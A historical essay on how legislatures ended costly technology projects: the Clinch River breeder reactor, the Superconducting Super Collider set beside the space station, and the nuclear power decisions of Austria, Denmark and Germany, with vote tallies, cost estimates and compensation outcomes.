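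These groups expected the same vote to have opposite effects. Sokolski thought that canceling Clinch River would help the nuclear industry, and told *Science* that clever opponents of nuclear power would keep the project going for a few more years as an embarrassment. An executive at Combustion Engineering, which made conventional reactors, secretly helped him because he feared that breeder subsidies would in effect nationalize the industry. The groups could still work together because Congress was voting on one item in a spending bill, so they didn't have to agree on an energy policy to replace the project. A vote on the government's wider breeder research would probably have divided them, since Humphrey supported that research.

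### The votes

| Date | Chamber and question | Vote | Effect on Clinch River | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 4, 1981 | Senate: table an amendment halving the money | 48–46 | Continued | LCV |
| December 14, 1982 | House: remove all the money | 217–196 | Lost its money in the House | LCV |
| December 16, 1982 | Senate: put the money back | 49–48 | Continued, but without construction | LCV |
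| October 26, 1983 | Senate: table an amendment providing $1.5 billion | 56–40 | Ended | Congressional Record |

The votes in November 1981 and October 1983 were both on motions to table, but a yea supported the reactor in the first and opposed it in the second. *The Clinch River Folly* (England, 1982) reports that the project also survived by one vote in September 1982, when three unsympathetic senators were out of town.

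After the two chambers disagreed in December 1982, a conference committee allowed engineering and site preparation but no new construction. Congress also told the Energy Department to "vigorously explore" ways for private companies to pay more.

### Private money as a test

The department sent Congress its plan on August 1, 1983. GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) put spending so far at $1.66 billion and the cost of finishing at another $2.5 billion, of which $1 billion would come from private sources. GAO's more detailed review, *Comments on a Plan for Obtaining Private Financing* (1983), broke the $1 billion down into $675 million in short-term loans, $150 million from selling shares in the reactor and $175 million from the utilities. The utilities' money was the unpaid part of their old pledge, which they owed whether or not Congress adopted the plan.

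The lenders and shareholders would have taken almost no risk. Federally guaranteed bonds would repay the loans, and if electricity sales didn't cover the bonds, taxpayers would make up the difference. Investors would get their money back with interest if the reactor was never finished, and compensation if Congress changed the tax laws that made the investment attractive. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) calculated that the arrangement would cost the government almost $250 million more than paying for the reactor directly, and estimated the shareholders' after-tax return at about 37%.

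McClure argued that the critics were applying the wrong test. He said Congress had asked for a smaller demand on the federal budget and more private participation, and had not asked investors to share the risks of a research project. He also asked Senator Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat, how much private industry was contributing to research on nuclear fusion. Bumpers knew of none, but thought the government was right to pay for long-term, high-risk work that might solve the country's electricity problems.

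The distinction is reasonable, because companies rarely pay for research whose benefits are decades away and open to competitors. A demonstration plant is supposed to prepare a technology for the market, so investors' opinion of that market matters more. Even McClure agreed that the country wouldn't need commercial breeders before the next century. The investors' caution was good evidence that the plant was premature, but weak evidence about whether breeders would ever be worthwhile.

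The project lost some of its supporters over the plan. Senator Roger Jepsen, an Iowa Republican, had voted for the reactor the year before to give the energy secretary time to find private money. He now voted against it because the government would still guarantee more than $1 billion. Alan Simpson of Wyoming, who chaired the Senate's nuclear regulation subcommittee and strongly favored nuclear power, said the question was one of economics. He also rejected the argument from sunk costs, listing other federal projects that had continued because people thought it was too late to stop them.

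In the final vote, the Senate opposed the reactor 56 to 40, with 33 Democrats and 23 Republicans against it and 30 Republicans and 10 Democrats for it. Opponents had lost by one vote in December, and a switch by eight senators would have been enough to give them a margin of about this size.

### Why it ended in 1983

Changes in the energy market did the most to weaken the case for Clinch River. Growth in electricity demand had fallen from 7% a year in the 1960s to less than 3%. Science reported that breeders would become competitive only when uranium cost between $120 and $280 a pound in 1980 dollars, and the Energy Department expected a price of $48 in 1995. But Congress kept funding the project for years after Carter's advisers told him that the AEC had greatly exaggerated the coming uranium shortage, so cheap uranium explains the project's vulnerability better than the timing of its defeat.

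Thomas Cochran and colleagues give proliferation as a main cause, along with economics. Cochran had himself opposed the reactor at the time, as a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Concern about proliferation clearly influenced Carter, but Hart complained in 1983 that the debates had seldom touched on it, and neither Jepsen nor Simpson gave it as a reason. There is less evidence that safety mattered. An unnamed Senate aide told Sokolski that several supporters changed their votes after hearing of an Energy Department film in which liquid sodium made concrete explode, but Cochran and colleagues doubt that safety was decisive.

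Baker's support both helped and hurt the project. Humphrey said that only Baker's personal popularity had kept it alive, and Sokolski writes that many House members had traded their votes for public works in their own districts. But the connection with Baker helped to turn Heritage against the reactor, and newspapers came to treat it as his pet project. Concern about the deficit probably hurt it too, particularly once the sponsors proposed borrowing $1 billion outside the official budget.

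I think the financing plan is the most likely explanation for the timing, because it gave senators who supported nuclear power a respectable reason to change sides. Senators also had better information than they'd had on the supersonic airliner, because much of the evidence against the reactor came from GAO and the CBO, which worked for Congress, rather than from volunteers.

### Fast reactors after the vote

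Senator Strom Thurmond of South Carolina had warned that stopping would give economic competitors an advantage in energy. Britain, France, West Germany, Japan, India and the Soviet Union already had breeder programs, so the vote didn't push the work abroad, and these countries have gained little advantage from their programs. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *History and status of fast breeder reactor programs worldwide* (2010) counted more than $50 billion of spending across all countries and found that none had built a breeder close to competing with ordinary reactors. West Germany finished one at Kalkar but never started it. According to Sokolski, Britain, France, Germany and Japan had no commercial-sized breeders operating by 2019, although Russia, China and India were still pursuing new fast reactors.

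In the United States, Humphrey had promised that breeder research would continue without Clinch River, and McClure had predicted that the research would lose support. Both were partly right. A large test reactor in Washington State ran until 1992, and a laboratory in Idaho developed a new design until Congress ended its funding in 1994. For at least fifteen years after that, American work on fast reactors consisted mostly of paper studies.

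TerraPower, which Bill Gates backs, is now building a sodium-cooled fast reactor in Wyoming. It announced the start of construction in April 2026. The reactor, called Natrium, has a planned capacity of 345 megawatts, almost exactly that of Clinch River. The World Nuclear Association's *Fast Neutron Reactors* lists it among the designs receiving significant American funding. Bechtel, the main contractor, withdrew from the project's next phase in September (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026), but TerraPower still plans to have the reactor in service in 2031 (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026).

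## The Superconducting Super Collider and the space station, 1993

In June 1993, ten years after Congress ended Clinch River, the House voted on the country's two most prominent science projects. On June 23, it kept the space station by 216 votes to 215, a margin that shocked the station's backers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993). The next day it voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas. Both projects were far over their original cost estimates, and President Clinton supported both. Because the same members voted on both in the same week, comparing the two projects is a better test of what protects a program than studying either alone.

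### What the collider was for

A collider drives two beams of particles around a ring in opposite directions until they crash. Some of the collision's energy turns into new particles, and heavier particles take more energy to make. The SSC's protons would have circled a 54-mile tunnel near Waxahachie and collided with an energy of 40 trillion electron volts (TeV), about 20 times what the most powerful American machine could reach.

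Physicists hoped above all to find the Higgs boson. The historian Kevles writes in *Good-bye to the SSC* (1995) that the Standard Model, the prevailing theory of particles and forces, needed an unseen field to explain why particles have mass. The Higgs boson would be evidence of that field, but theorists expected the particle to be too heavy for existing machines to produce.

The Reagan administration also wanted to regain the lead in particle physics from CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. Riordan (2016), in *A Bridge Too Far*, argues that this ambition, more than the science, set the collider's energy at 40 TeV. CERN was already digging a tunnel that could later house a 14 TeV machine, so a modest American collider would have raised the question of why the United States didn't join the European one. When costs rose in 1989, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky suggested reducing the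 energy to 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars, but an advisory panel unanimously preferred 40 TeV.

### How $5 billion became $11 billion

In 1987 the Energy Department gave Congress a cost estimate of $5.3 billion for the collider. It raised the estimate to $5.9 billion in 1989, the same year the House voted 330 to 93 against cutting the project. In January 1991 it raised the estimate again, to $8.25 billion, after designers had widened the opening in the magnets that the beams would pass through. Congress's auditors put the total above $11 billion in June 1993 (GAO, *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, 1993).

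Much of the last increase came from accounting and delay. The department had left $1.2 billion out of its $8.25 billion estimate, mostly for detectors and preparations for operation, because it expected to find that money elsewhere. GAO calculated that limits on annual funding would add another $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion by lengthening construction. These two items brought the total to at least $11 billion, before any overruns by contractors. Congress had given the project less than it requested, and Clinton's first budget stretched construction by three more years to reduce the annual cost. Elected officials had therefore caused part of the increase that critics blamed on the project.

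By the fall of 1993 the project had spent about $2 billion and was one-fifth complete, with almost 15 miles of tunnel.

### Physicists against physicists

Like the supersonic airliner, the SSC had prominent scientific opponents, but most of them objected to its share of the budget rather than to the quality of its science. A 1990 law capped several categories of federal spending separately, so savings on defense couldn't pay for research, and physicists in other fields feared the collider's growing costs would come out of their grants. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solids and liquids, told Congress that particle physics already received about ten times as much money per researcher as other fields, and that his own field had produced far more of practical value.

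The SSC's promoters made this quarrel worse by exaggerating the collider's benefits. A deputy energy secretary told a congressional committee that work on its magnets had made magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) possible. Nicolaas Bloembergen, another Nobel laureate, replied that MRI would be "alive and well today" even if the country's main particle physics laboratory had never existed. Representative Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, led the opposition with Jim Slattery, a Kansas Democrat. Boehlert told the House that the collider would not cure cancer or win the World Series for the Chicago Cubs.

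Representative Robert Livingston of Louisiana, a supporter, answered the complaint about other sciences by pointing out that the National Institutes of Health received $10 billion to $11 billion every year (AIP, *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding*, 1993). The collider would cost about that much in total. This was a fair reply on behalf of science as a whole, but it wouldn't have reassured physicists, whose grants came from much smaller budgets.

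### Poor accounts and missing partners

The collider's managers gave opponents an easier argument. Their contract required a system that compared spending with progress to predict the final cost. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) found in February that it still wasn't fully working. The contractor for tunnels and buildings was 19% behind schedule and 51% over budget, which implied an overrun of $630 million if the trend continued. The Energy Department objected that such trends were unreliable so early in construction, and GAO itself couldn't say how much they would change the total cost.

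In June the department's investigators reported lavish spending at the project's offices, including $56,000 on potted plants, according to Time's *The $2 Billion Hole* (1993). The sums were tiny beside the project's estimated $11 billion cost, but Senator Malcolm Wallop, who supported the collider, thought small scandals were unusually damaging because they were about the only part of the project that members of Congress could understand.

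The Reagan and Bush administrations had also assured Congress that a third of the construction money would come from outside the federal government. Texas promised $1 billion. Foreign countries were supposed to provide $1.7 billion, much of it from Japan. By 1992 only India had made a pledge, of $50 million in goods and services. Early in 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary circulated a draft letter in which Clinton would ask Japan's prime minister for $1 billion. Riordan found memos in Clinton's presidential library showing that the National Security Council objected strongly. It feared that Japan would think the collider mattered more to Clinton than Japanese aid to Russia, and Clinton never sent the letter.

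Kevles notes that members of Congress wanted other countries' money for the collider but didn't want to share the jobs or the technology. The collider was also hard to sell abroad because it was meant to restore American supremacy.

### The votes

To make the two projects comparable, the table puts votes to end each project first and votes to keep it second.

| Chamber and date | Collider | Space station | Source |
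|---|---|---|---|
| House, 1992 | 232–181 | 181–237 | AIP |
| Senate, 1992 | 32–62 | 34–63 | AIP |
| House, June 1993 | 280–150 | 215–216, then 196–220 | AIP; Los Angeles Times |
| Senate, September 1993 | 42–57 | 40–59 | Voteview; AIP |
| House, later votes | 282–143 (October 1993) | 155–278 (June 1994) | AIP; AIP |

The Senate treated the projects almost identically in both years. In 1992 it restored the collider's funding after the House voted to end it, and the final bill kept the money, which infuriated the collider's opponents in the House. J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded the collider, had once opposed the project. He changed his mind after General Dynamics chose his state for a magnet factory, though he also became sincerely interested in the Higgs boson.

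The opponents expected Johnston to try the same thing in 1993. In a letter, 117 House members asked for negotiators who would defend the House's position and threatened to defeat any bill that contained money for the collider, the American Institute of Physics reported in its policy bulletin. On September 30 the Senate voted 57 to 42 to table Dale Bumpers's amendment to end the project. Bumpers had also opposed Clinch River. The conference committee, made up entirely of the collider's supporters, then gave the project the full $640 million that Clinton had requested.

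The compromise bill came back to the House on October 19. According to AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993), John Myers, an Indiana Republican who supported the collider, tried to avoid a direct vote by proposing to return the bill to the committee without instructions. The House voted 264 to 159 to keep his motion open to changes. Slattery then proposed returning the bill with instructions to terminate the collider, and won by 282 to 143. Some accounts give 283 to 143, including the American Physical Society's history *Congress Cancels Funding for the SSC*, which also misdates the vote to October 27. AIP's list of the members who voted supports the lower figure.

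Two days later the conference committee ended the project, and Clinton signed the bill on October 29 "with regrets", according to Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993). A conference committee had restored the supersonic airliner's funding in 1970, but the collider's supporters failed to get the same result because a large House majority was willing to hold up the whole energy and water bill. AIP suggested that the supporters probably also lost their last chance of a compromise by excluding the critics and insisting on full funding.

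### What the opponents were voting against

*A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat* (1993) describes a poll by the magazine *Science* of House members who had changed sides on the collider between 1992 and June 1993. Most still approved of the physics but regarded their vote as a necessary attack on the deficit. The article concluded that the collider might recover by the fall because the opposition was so shallow. It was probably right about the motives, but the collider did not recover. Members who had nothing against the collider still found voting against it a useful way to show that they were cutting spending, and they had just as much reason to do so in October.

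Kevles points out that longer-serving members opposed the collider by 200 to 111, although many people blamed its defeat on first-term members, who had campaigned on reducing waste. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) counted 81 votes against the collider among the 113 first-term members who voted in October. If they had divided in the same proportion as the longer-serving members, the collider would have gained only about eight votes, and it needed about 70.

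Both parties helped defeat the SSC. In October, 85 Democrats and 58 Republicans supported it, roughly a third of each party in the House. Kevles found conservatives among the opponents but proportionately more liberals, some of whom resented paying for a collider while Congress cut vaccination, nutrition and education. The deficit clearly mattered to both groups, but it can't explain the whole result, because the same House kept a space station that would cost more than twice as much.

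### Why the space station survived

President Reagan had announced the station in 1984 at a development cost of $8 billion. NASA's estimate later passed $35 billion, a larger increase than the collider's. By June 1993 NASA had spent $9 billion on the station, and Clinton was proposing a smaller version for about $25 billion.

One changed vote would have ended the space station on June 23, so almost anything that helped it may have been decisive. Saving the collider the next day would have taken 65 changed votes. Most of the difference in support came from Republicans, 112 of whom backed the station and about 65 the collider. Among Democrats, 104 backed the station and 85 the collider. Tim Roemer, the Indiana Democrat who led the campaign against the station, voted for the collider in October.

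The most common explanation is jobs. *Congress, Constituency, And Jobs* (Handberg, 2001) argues that NASA built national support by distributing its contracts, while members of Congress saw the collider as a Texas project. The collider's managers placed about 20,000 contracts across most states, but the bulk of the purchasing went to five. Slattery argued that most states would pay more than they received, an argument that had also helped to defeat the supersonic airliner.

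Jobs didn't guarantee a member's vote. In California, where the station employed more than 4,000 people, 18 of the 52 representatives voted to cancel it. Charles Schumer of New York mocked NASA's figure of 153 jobs for his state, at more than $126,000 each. But the delegations from Alabama, Florida and Texas, where much of the work was, supported the station almost unanimously, and it couldn't have survived by one vote without them. The collider had no comparable bloc outside Texas and Louisiana.

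The 1993 result is harder to attribute to foreign partnership. Other countries had followed the American lead on the station but not on the collider, which gave the station's supporters an argument. But in the speeches excerpted in AIP's *Excerpts from House Debate on Space Station Appropriations* (1993), members talked about jobs, exploration, cost and management rather than obligations to allies. The agreement with Russia came later, and AIP's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) lists it among the main reasons the station won by 123 votes that year.

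The redesign probably helped the station in 1993. Clinton had told NASA to reduce the station's cost over five years from $14.4 billion to $9 billion. The cheapest design missed that target, but he could still offer the House a smaller station, 30% fewer managers and a single main contractor. Louis Stokes, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, made his support conditional on the management changes. By contrast, when members voted on the collider, its new plan had reduced annual spending but raised the total cost. However, the House had supported an earlier, more expensive station by 237 to 181 in 1992. The redesign may have limited the loss of support since then, but it didn't reverse it.

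The president's effort is the weakest explanation for the different outcomes. Vice President Al Gore lobbied members for the station at the Capitol on the day of the vote, and NASA's administrator made more than 100 telephone calls. But the White House worked for the collider too. Clinton warned in his *Letter to Representative William H. Natcher on the Superconducting Super Collider* (1993) that abandoning it would compromise American leadership in basic science. Gore told Texas Democrats that the administration gave it "very strong support", according to AIP's *White House Expresses Strong Support for SSC* (1993). Riordan's *Issues that pushed the SSC's demise* (2017) calls Clinton's support lukewarm and says President George H. W. Bush had made the collider a priority. However, the House had also voted to end the collider when Bush was president.

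Lobbying may have had more effect on the station's second vote, on June 28, after Gore met more than two dozen doubtful first-term Democrats. The station's margin grew from one vote to 24. But it gained only four votes, while its opponents lost 19, and 15 fewer members voted. AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993) mentions absences from an unusual Monday session as a possible cause, and they probably account for a good part of the change.

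Kevles prefers a broader explanation, that the collider lost its claim to national importance when the Cold War ended. Senator Dave Durenberger of Minnesota said he would have kept funding it if the country still faced a scientific rival like the Soviet Union. The end of the Cold War explains why big projects became vulnerable, but not why the station survived, since it had lost its Soviet rival too. The clearest difference is that more districts stood to lose from cancelling the station, and its sponsor was visibly cutting its cost.

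### From Texas to Geneva

Ending the collider saved no money in the first year, because Congress redirected the $640 million to closing it down. If GAO's estimate was right, the country and any foreign partners avoided more than $8 billion of later spending. APS found that other fields of physics received no increase as a result, so Anderson and his allies gained little. Kevles adds that Congress maintained substantial funding for much basic physics and began several new projects in particle physics the same year.

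CERN had been planning its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) since 1984. The vote removed the LHC's main rival and moved American physicists and money to the LHC. An advisory panel recommended in 1994 that the United States take a significant part in the project, according to *How hadron collider experiments contributed to the development of QCD* (2018). In December 1997 the U.S. government agreed to contribute $531 million in goods and services (CERN, 1997). The agreement capped the American share, so Congress did not face another open-ended bill.

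The LHC's estimated cost also rose, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, and with labor and donated equipment the total approached $10 billion. *Tunnel Visions* (2015), by Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, attributes the project's survival partly to experienced managers and an existing tunnel. It also credits CERN's council, where representatives of the member countries' science ministries usually decide by consensus. No parliament could end the project in an annual budget vote. The council had also required firm commitments from more than 20 countries before it approved the full machine.

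In July 2012 physicists at the LHC announced that they had probably found the Higgs boson. The machine was running at only about half its designed energy of 14 TeV, which was enough because the particle was much lighter than most physicists had expected when they planned the SSC. Riordan thinks a 20 TeV collider, or a billion-dollar extension of the existing laboratory near Chicago, would probably have survived Congress and found the particle years earlier. That is plausible, but he admits that the planners lacked his hindsight. If the particle had been heavy, their larger machine might have been the only one able to produce it.

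Supporters were right that the United States would lose its lead in particle physics. American physicists still took part in the discovery of the Higgs boson at Europe's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), so the move to Europe preserved the SSC's main scientific purpose. The search at higher energies was lost, because the LHC was designed to reach only about a third of the SSC's 40 TeV. The decision to cancel the SSC has held for more than thirty years. A chemical manufacturer bought the Texas site in 2012, and *The Quest for Understanding* (2024) proposed building an upgraded version of the collider with magnets developed for the LHC.

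## Nuclear power in Austria, Denmark and Germany

Congress was able to end the supersonic airliner, the Clinch River breeder and the collider by withholding money because nobody else would pay for them. That would not have worked against ordinary nuclear power stations in the 1970s, because several companies sold them and utilities could pay for them out of customers' electricity bills. A parliament that didn't want nuclear power had to forbid it or plan the country's electricity supply without it.

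Austria's parliament voted against nuclear power in 1978, Denmark's in 1985, and Germany's in 2002 and again in 2011. The Austrian and Danish decisions still stood in 2026. Germany loosened its law in 2010 and adopted a stricter one eight months later. Sweden decided in 1980 to give up nuclear power, but it has since repealed its phase-out and now offers public money for new reactors.

### Austria's finished plant

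Austria built one nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, northwest of Vienna. Work started in 1972, and the plant was ready to run in 1978. It belonged to electricity companies that the federal government and the provinces controlled. Until the mid-1970s the main parties, the unions and the employers all supported nuclear power.

Opposition in Austria began with small local groups. *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, a guide from the Haus der Geschichte Österreich, the national museum of contemporary history, describes their demonstrations, public meetings and letters to newspapers, and an early protest march through the country by eight people. In 1976 and 1977 the government organized debates between experts to reassure the public, but the debates gave its critics a national audience.

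The Social Democrats under Chancellor Bruno Kreisky continued to back the plant. The conservative People's Party, the main opposition, withdrew its support in 1977, according to the museum's guide. According to another account from Haus der Geschichte Österreich, the party turned anti-nuclear "overnight" after Kreisky pushed through a referendum. If the later date is right, the switch looks more like an attempt to beat Kreisky than a change of mind about reactors.

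Kreisky's party had an absolute majority, so it could have opened the plant on its own. The Austrian Parliament's *Stenographisches Protokoll* (1978) lists 23 speakers in the nuclear debate of June 28, including Kreisky and the People's Party leader, Josef Taus. On July 7 the National Council, the lower house, passed a law that would put Zwentendorf into operation only if voters approved it, and the government expected a clear yes.

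On November 5, 1978, voters rejected the law by 50.5% to 49.5%. Surf Wiki's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum* gives 1,606,777 votes against and 1,576,709 in favor, on a turnout of about 64%. The museum's count of no votes is 469 lower. On either count, the plant would have opened if about 15,000 people had voted yes instead of no.

The margin was so small that almost anything could have decided the result, and many Austrians thought Kreisky himself had. During the campaign he told voters, "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign." This gave People's Party supporters a reason to vote against the plant whatever they thought of nuclear power. PLAGE, an Austrian anti-nuclear group, disputes this explanation, citing a poll from the summer of 1980 in which 52.5% of 1,500 people would still have voted no. The sample is too small to prove that opponents were in the majority.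 But Kreisky had by then won another election with a larger majority, so opposition to the plant evidently didn't depend on the hope of removing him.

Within six weeks, on December 15, parliament unanimously passed a law that forbade building nuclear power stations in Austria or starting up existing ones, according to the conservation group Naturschutzbund. The Social Democrats thus voted to prohibit a plant they had just campaigned to open. They probably wanted to keep the subject out of the election due in 1979.

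The plant's supporters didn't give up, and the owners kept Zwentendorf in working order for years. The parties had an understanding that lifting the ban would take a two-thirds majority in the National Council and a new referendum. The record of the Austrian Parliament (1985) for March 21 lists demands for roll-call votes in a debate on putting the plant into operation. The Social Democrats couldn't get the two-thirds majority, and the shareholders agreed to liquidate the company the same month. In 1999 parliament put the ban into a constitutional law, again unanimously, so repealing it now formally requires a two-thirds majority.

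The Zwentendorf plant cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, including maintenance and liquidation. Because its owners were public companies, Austrians paid as taxpayers and electricity customers, and no private investor sued. The country could manage without it because hydropower already supplied most of its electricity. But the utilities also built a coal and gas plant a few miles away at Dürnrohr, partly to use the power lines meant for the nuclear plant, and burned coal there until 2019.

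### Denmark's plans without reactors

Denmark never had a nuclear power station. Its utilities wanted to build some in the early 1970s, and the 1973 oil crisis strengthened their case, because the country got about nine tenths of its energy from imported oil. Successive governments kept 15 sites free for reactors.

The Danish opposition put an unusual amount of work into alternatives. *Danmark har klaret sig fint i 40 år uden atomkraft* (Olesen, Pedersen and Bendsen, 2025), an article by three environmental campaigners, reports that the main anti-nuclear organization, OOA, collected 168,498 signatures in six weeks in 1976. The same year, the government published an energy plan that included nuclear power, and a group of university researchers, including the physicist Niels I. Meyer, published one without it. The researchers produced a second alternative plan in 1983. Legislators on the left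 made similar proposals. In the 1975–76 session, Wilhjelm, a member of the small Left Socialist party, moved resolutions on wind power, natural gas pipelines, insulation, solar heating and power stations that also heat homes.

Denmark was short of energy and needed a replacement for reactors. The researchers gave its legislators one they could compare with the ministry's figures. The American critics of the supersonic airliner had only needed to show that it was a bad investment, since the country had other ways to fly.

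The majority depended on the Radical Liberals, a small centrist party. They supported the economic policy of Poul Schlüter's government of four center-right parties, which had been in office since 1982 with a minority of seats, but sided with the left on the environment and defense. Folketingstidende (1985), the Danish Parliament's official record, shows how quickly the majority could change. On March 29, 1985, the Radical Liberals helped the government pass a law on farm loans by 75 to 72. The next item was a resolution on energy planning without nuclear power, which the Radical Liberal Lone Dybkjær had introduced with a Social Democrat and members of two parties further left.

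In the resolution, parliament told the government to plan public energy supply on the assumption that Denmark would not use nuclear power. It passed by 79 to 67, according to Olesen and colleagues. A month later, on April 30, parliament voted 74 to 62 to release the 15 sites. Christian Christensen, the environment minister, had argued in January that nuclear power would be better for the environment, Folketingstidende records. He now called it unwise to risk giving up nuclear power for good, but promised that the government would "naturally" follow the majority and release the sites by September 1. The government could lose and stay in office because the Radical Liberals weren't threatening to bring it down.

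The right-wing, anti-tax Progress Party also supported the second decision, although it had wanted a referendum on nuclear power. Its spokesman explained that, since parliament had now made its decision, leaving the land idle would be a waste. So the first decision led people who hadn't necessarily agreed with it to vote for the second.

Much of the April debate, which Folketingstidende prints in full, was about whether one parliament should make it harder for a later one to reverse its decision. The March resolution excluded nuclear power with "the knowledge and technology" then available, which left room for reconsideration. Hanne Severinsen of the Liberals complained that the majority was locking nuclear power in a drawer and throwing away the key. If Denmark wanted reactors in 25 years, she said, it would have nowhere to put them. Margrete Auken of the Socialist People's Party answered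 that it made no sense to reserve large parts of the country for something people might think of one day. Both had a point, since releasing the land helped the municipalities at once but also made the decision harder to reverse than its wording suggested.

### Coal and gas before wind

Denmark could refuse nuclear power in 1985 partly because it had other fuels. Its utilities had converted many power stations from oil to coal after the first oil crisis. Folketingstidende records that in the 1982–83 session a member asked the energy minister whether Denmark could afford to keep rejecting what the member called the cheapest and cleanest form of energy while planning larger ports for more coal. The member also claimed that the Liberals had accepted natural gas only in return for a promised referendum on nuclear power. The gas came from Danish fields in the North Sea, and developing it served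 the government's aim, set in the 1970s, of cutting dependence on imported oil and using domestic sources.

Wind supplied 0.2% of the electricity used in Denmark in 1985 and 12% in 2000, according to Olesen and colleagues. Over the same period, small local plants that produced both heat and electricity grew from 1% to 25% of supply, and carbon dioxide emissions from electricity and heating fell by 30%. The campaigners credit the 1985 decision with setting this direction. It may well have helped, since planners could no longer wait for reactors, but the campaigners also describe more direct causes, including a 1990 energy plan and a rule guaranteeing wind cooperatives 85% of the price consumers paid.

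For at least the first decade, Denmark's alternative to nuclear power was mostly coal, which still produced about 90% of its electricity in 1990. Reactors ordered in the late 1970s could have displaced much of that coal years before wind did. The environment minister's 1985 objection therefore looks stronger now than it probably did to his opponents, few of whom were thinking about the climate.

The decision cost the state little directly. No utility had begun a plant, so nobody could claim compensation for one.

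### Germany changes its mind

Nuclear power supplied about 30% of Germany's electricity in 2000. That year the governing coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, under Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, reached an agreement with the four big nuclear utilities. Parliament turned it into a law that took effect in April 2002. The law banned new plants and gave each existing plant an allowance of electricity it could still generate. The allowances totalled about 2,600 terawatt-hours and were set so that plants would run for an average of 32 years from opening. Owners could transfer allowances from older plants to newer ones. The state paid the owners nothing because they had accepted the arrangement.

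The Christian Democrats and the free-market FDP opposed the law and promised to change it. They won the 2009 election, and on October 28, 2010, they extended the plants' lives by a vote of 308 to 289. The seven oldest reactors gained eight years and the other ten gained 14. In return the companies had to pay a new tax on nuclear fuel and contribute to a fund for renewable energy. The government called nuclear power a bridge to renewables. The Social Democrats and Greens said they would undo the extension when they returned to power.

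On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. German Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension of reactors' operating lives on March 14. The next day she and the leaders of the states with reactors agreed to shut the seven oldest for three months. They imposed this moratorium without a vote in parliament, under a section of the nuclear law that lets regulators respond to danger. Courts later ruled that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully in closing the Biblis plant, partly because it hadn't given the owner a proper hearing.

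Merkel had political reasons to hurry. On March 27 her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed since 1953, which gave the Greens their first state premiership. She told parliament in June that Fukushima had changed her view of nuclear power, because it had shown that even a highly developed country couldn't control the risks. Both explanations can be true, and we can't tell from the election how much each contributed.

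Two expert bodies advised the government on different questions. The Reactor Safety Commission, made up mostly of engineers, examined the 17 plants in about two months. It found them better protected against floods and loss of power than Fukushima had been, and gave no technical reason to close them at once. The 17-member Ethics Commission was led by Klaus Töpfer, a former environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, president of the national research foundation. It included church leaders, scientists, politicians, a trade unionist and the head of the chemical company BASF, but nobody from the nuclear utilities.

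Some members of the Ethics Commission held that a nuclear catastrophe could be so large and long-lasting that nobody should weigh it against ordinary costs and benefits. Others were willing to compare the danger with the risks of coal and other energy sources. On May 30 the commission concluded that people with either view could support phasing out nuclear power within a decade, because Germany had less risky ways to produce its electricity. This gave conservatives grounds to vote for the phase-out without accepting the Greens' whole argument. But Merkel had appointed the commission after suspending the extension and gave it only eight weeks, so its report probably reinforced a decision she had largely made.

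On June 30 the Bundestag, the lower house, approved the new law by 513 votes to 79, with eight abstentions. Most of the opposition came from the Left Party, which wanted a faster exit and a constitutional ban. The law permanently closed eight reactors and set closing dates for the other nine, the last in December 2022. The 2002 law had let owners keep their plants open longer by generating less electricity, but the new dates were fixed.

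Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested the agreement in 2022, when Germany lost most of its Russian gas. Three reactors were still running, and the Social Democrats, Greens and FDP, now governing together, argued for months over how long to keep them running. In November the Bundestag voted 375 to 216, with 70 abstentions, to extend their operation until April 15, 2023, and they closed on that date.

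### Paying the owners

Of these cases, Germany's phase-out best shows what a legislature owes when it closes profitable private plants. E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law in the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld most of it in December 2016. The court held that parliament could respond to Fukushima even without new evidence of danger at German plants, and that it could withdraw, without compensation, the extra operating years it had granted in 2010.

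The court made two exceptions. The fixed closing dates prevented RWE and Vattenfall from generating all the electricity that the 2002 law had allotted them, and they could not use enough of the remainder in other plants. The state also had to compensate companies for investments they made between October 28, 2010, and March 16, 2011, because they had been entitled to rely on the extension.

Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but in 2020 the court found that the law was inadequate and had never properly taken effect. In 2021 the government agreed to pay €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million. Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, also dropped an international arbitration claim for more than €4 billion.

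Most of the compensation was for electricity that the 2002 law had allowed the plants to generate but that they never produced. Only about €140 million was for investments made during the five-month extension, so reversing the extension added little to the total. The compensation was small next to the roughly €24 billion that the operators paid into a public fund in 2017, when the government took over storing their waste. The government could afford to close private plants mainly because the court treated the owners as entitled to what parliament had specifically promised them, not to all the profit they might have earned.

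### Accidents as a trigger

The Fukushima accident led Germany to decide in 2011 to phase out nuclear power, but the country had already passed a phase-out law in 2002. In October 2010, almost half the Bundestag had voted against extending the operating lives of reactors. After the accident, Merkel therefore had to persuade only her own coalition, and she could build on the structure of the earlier law.

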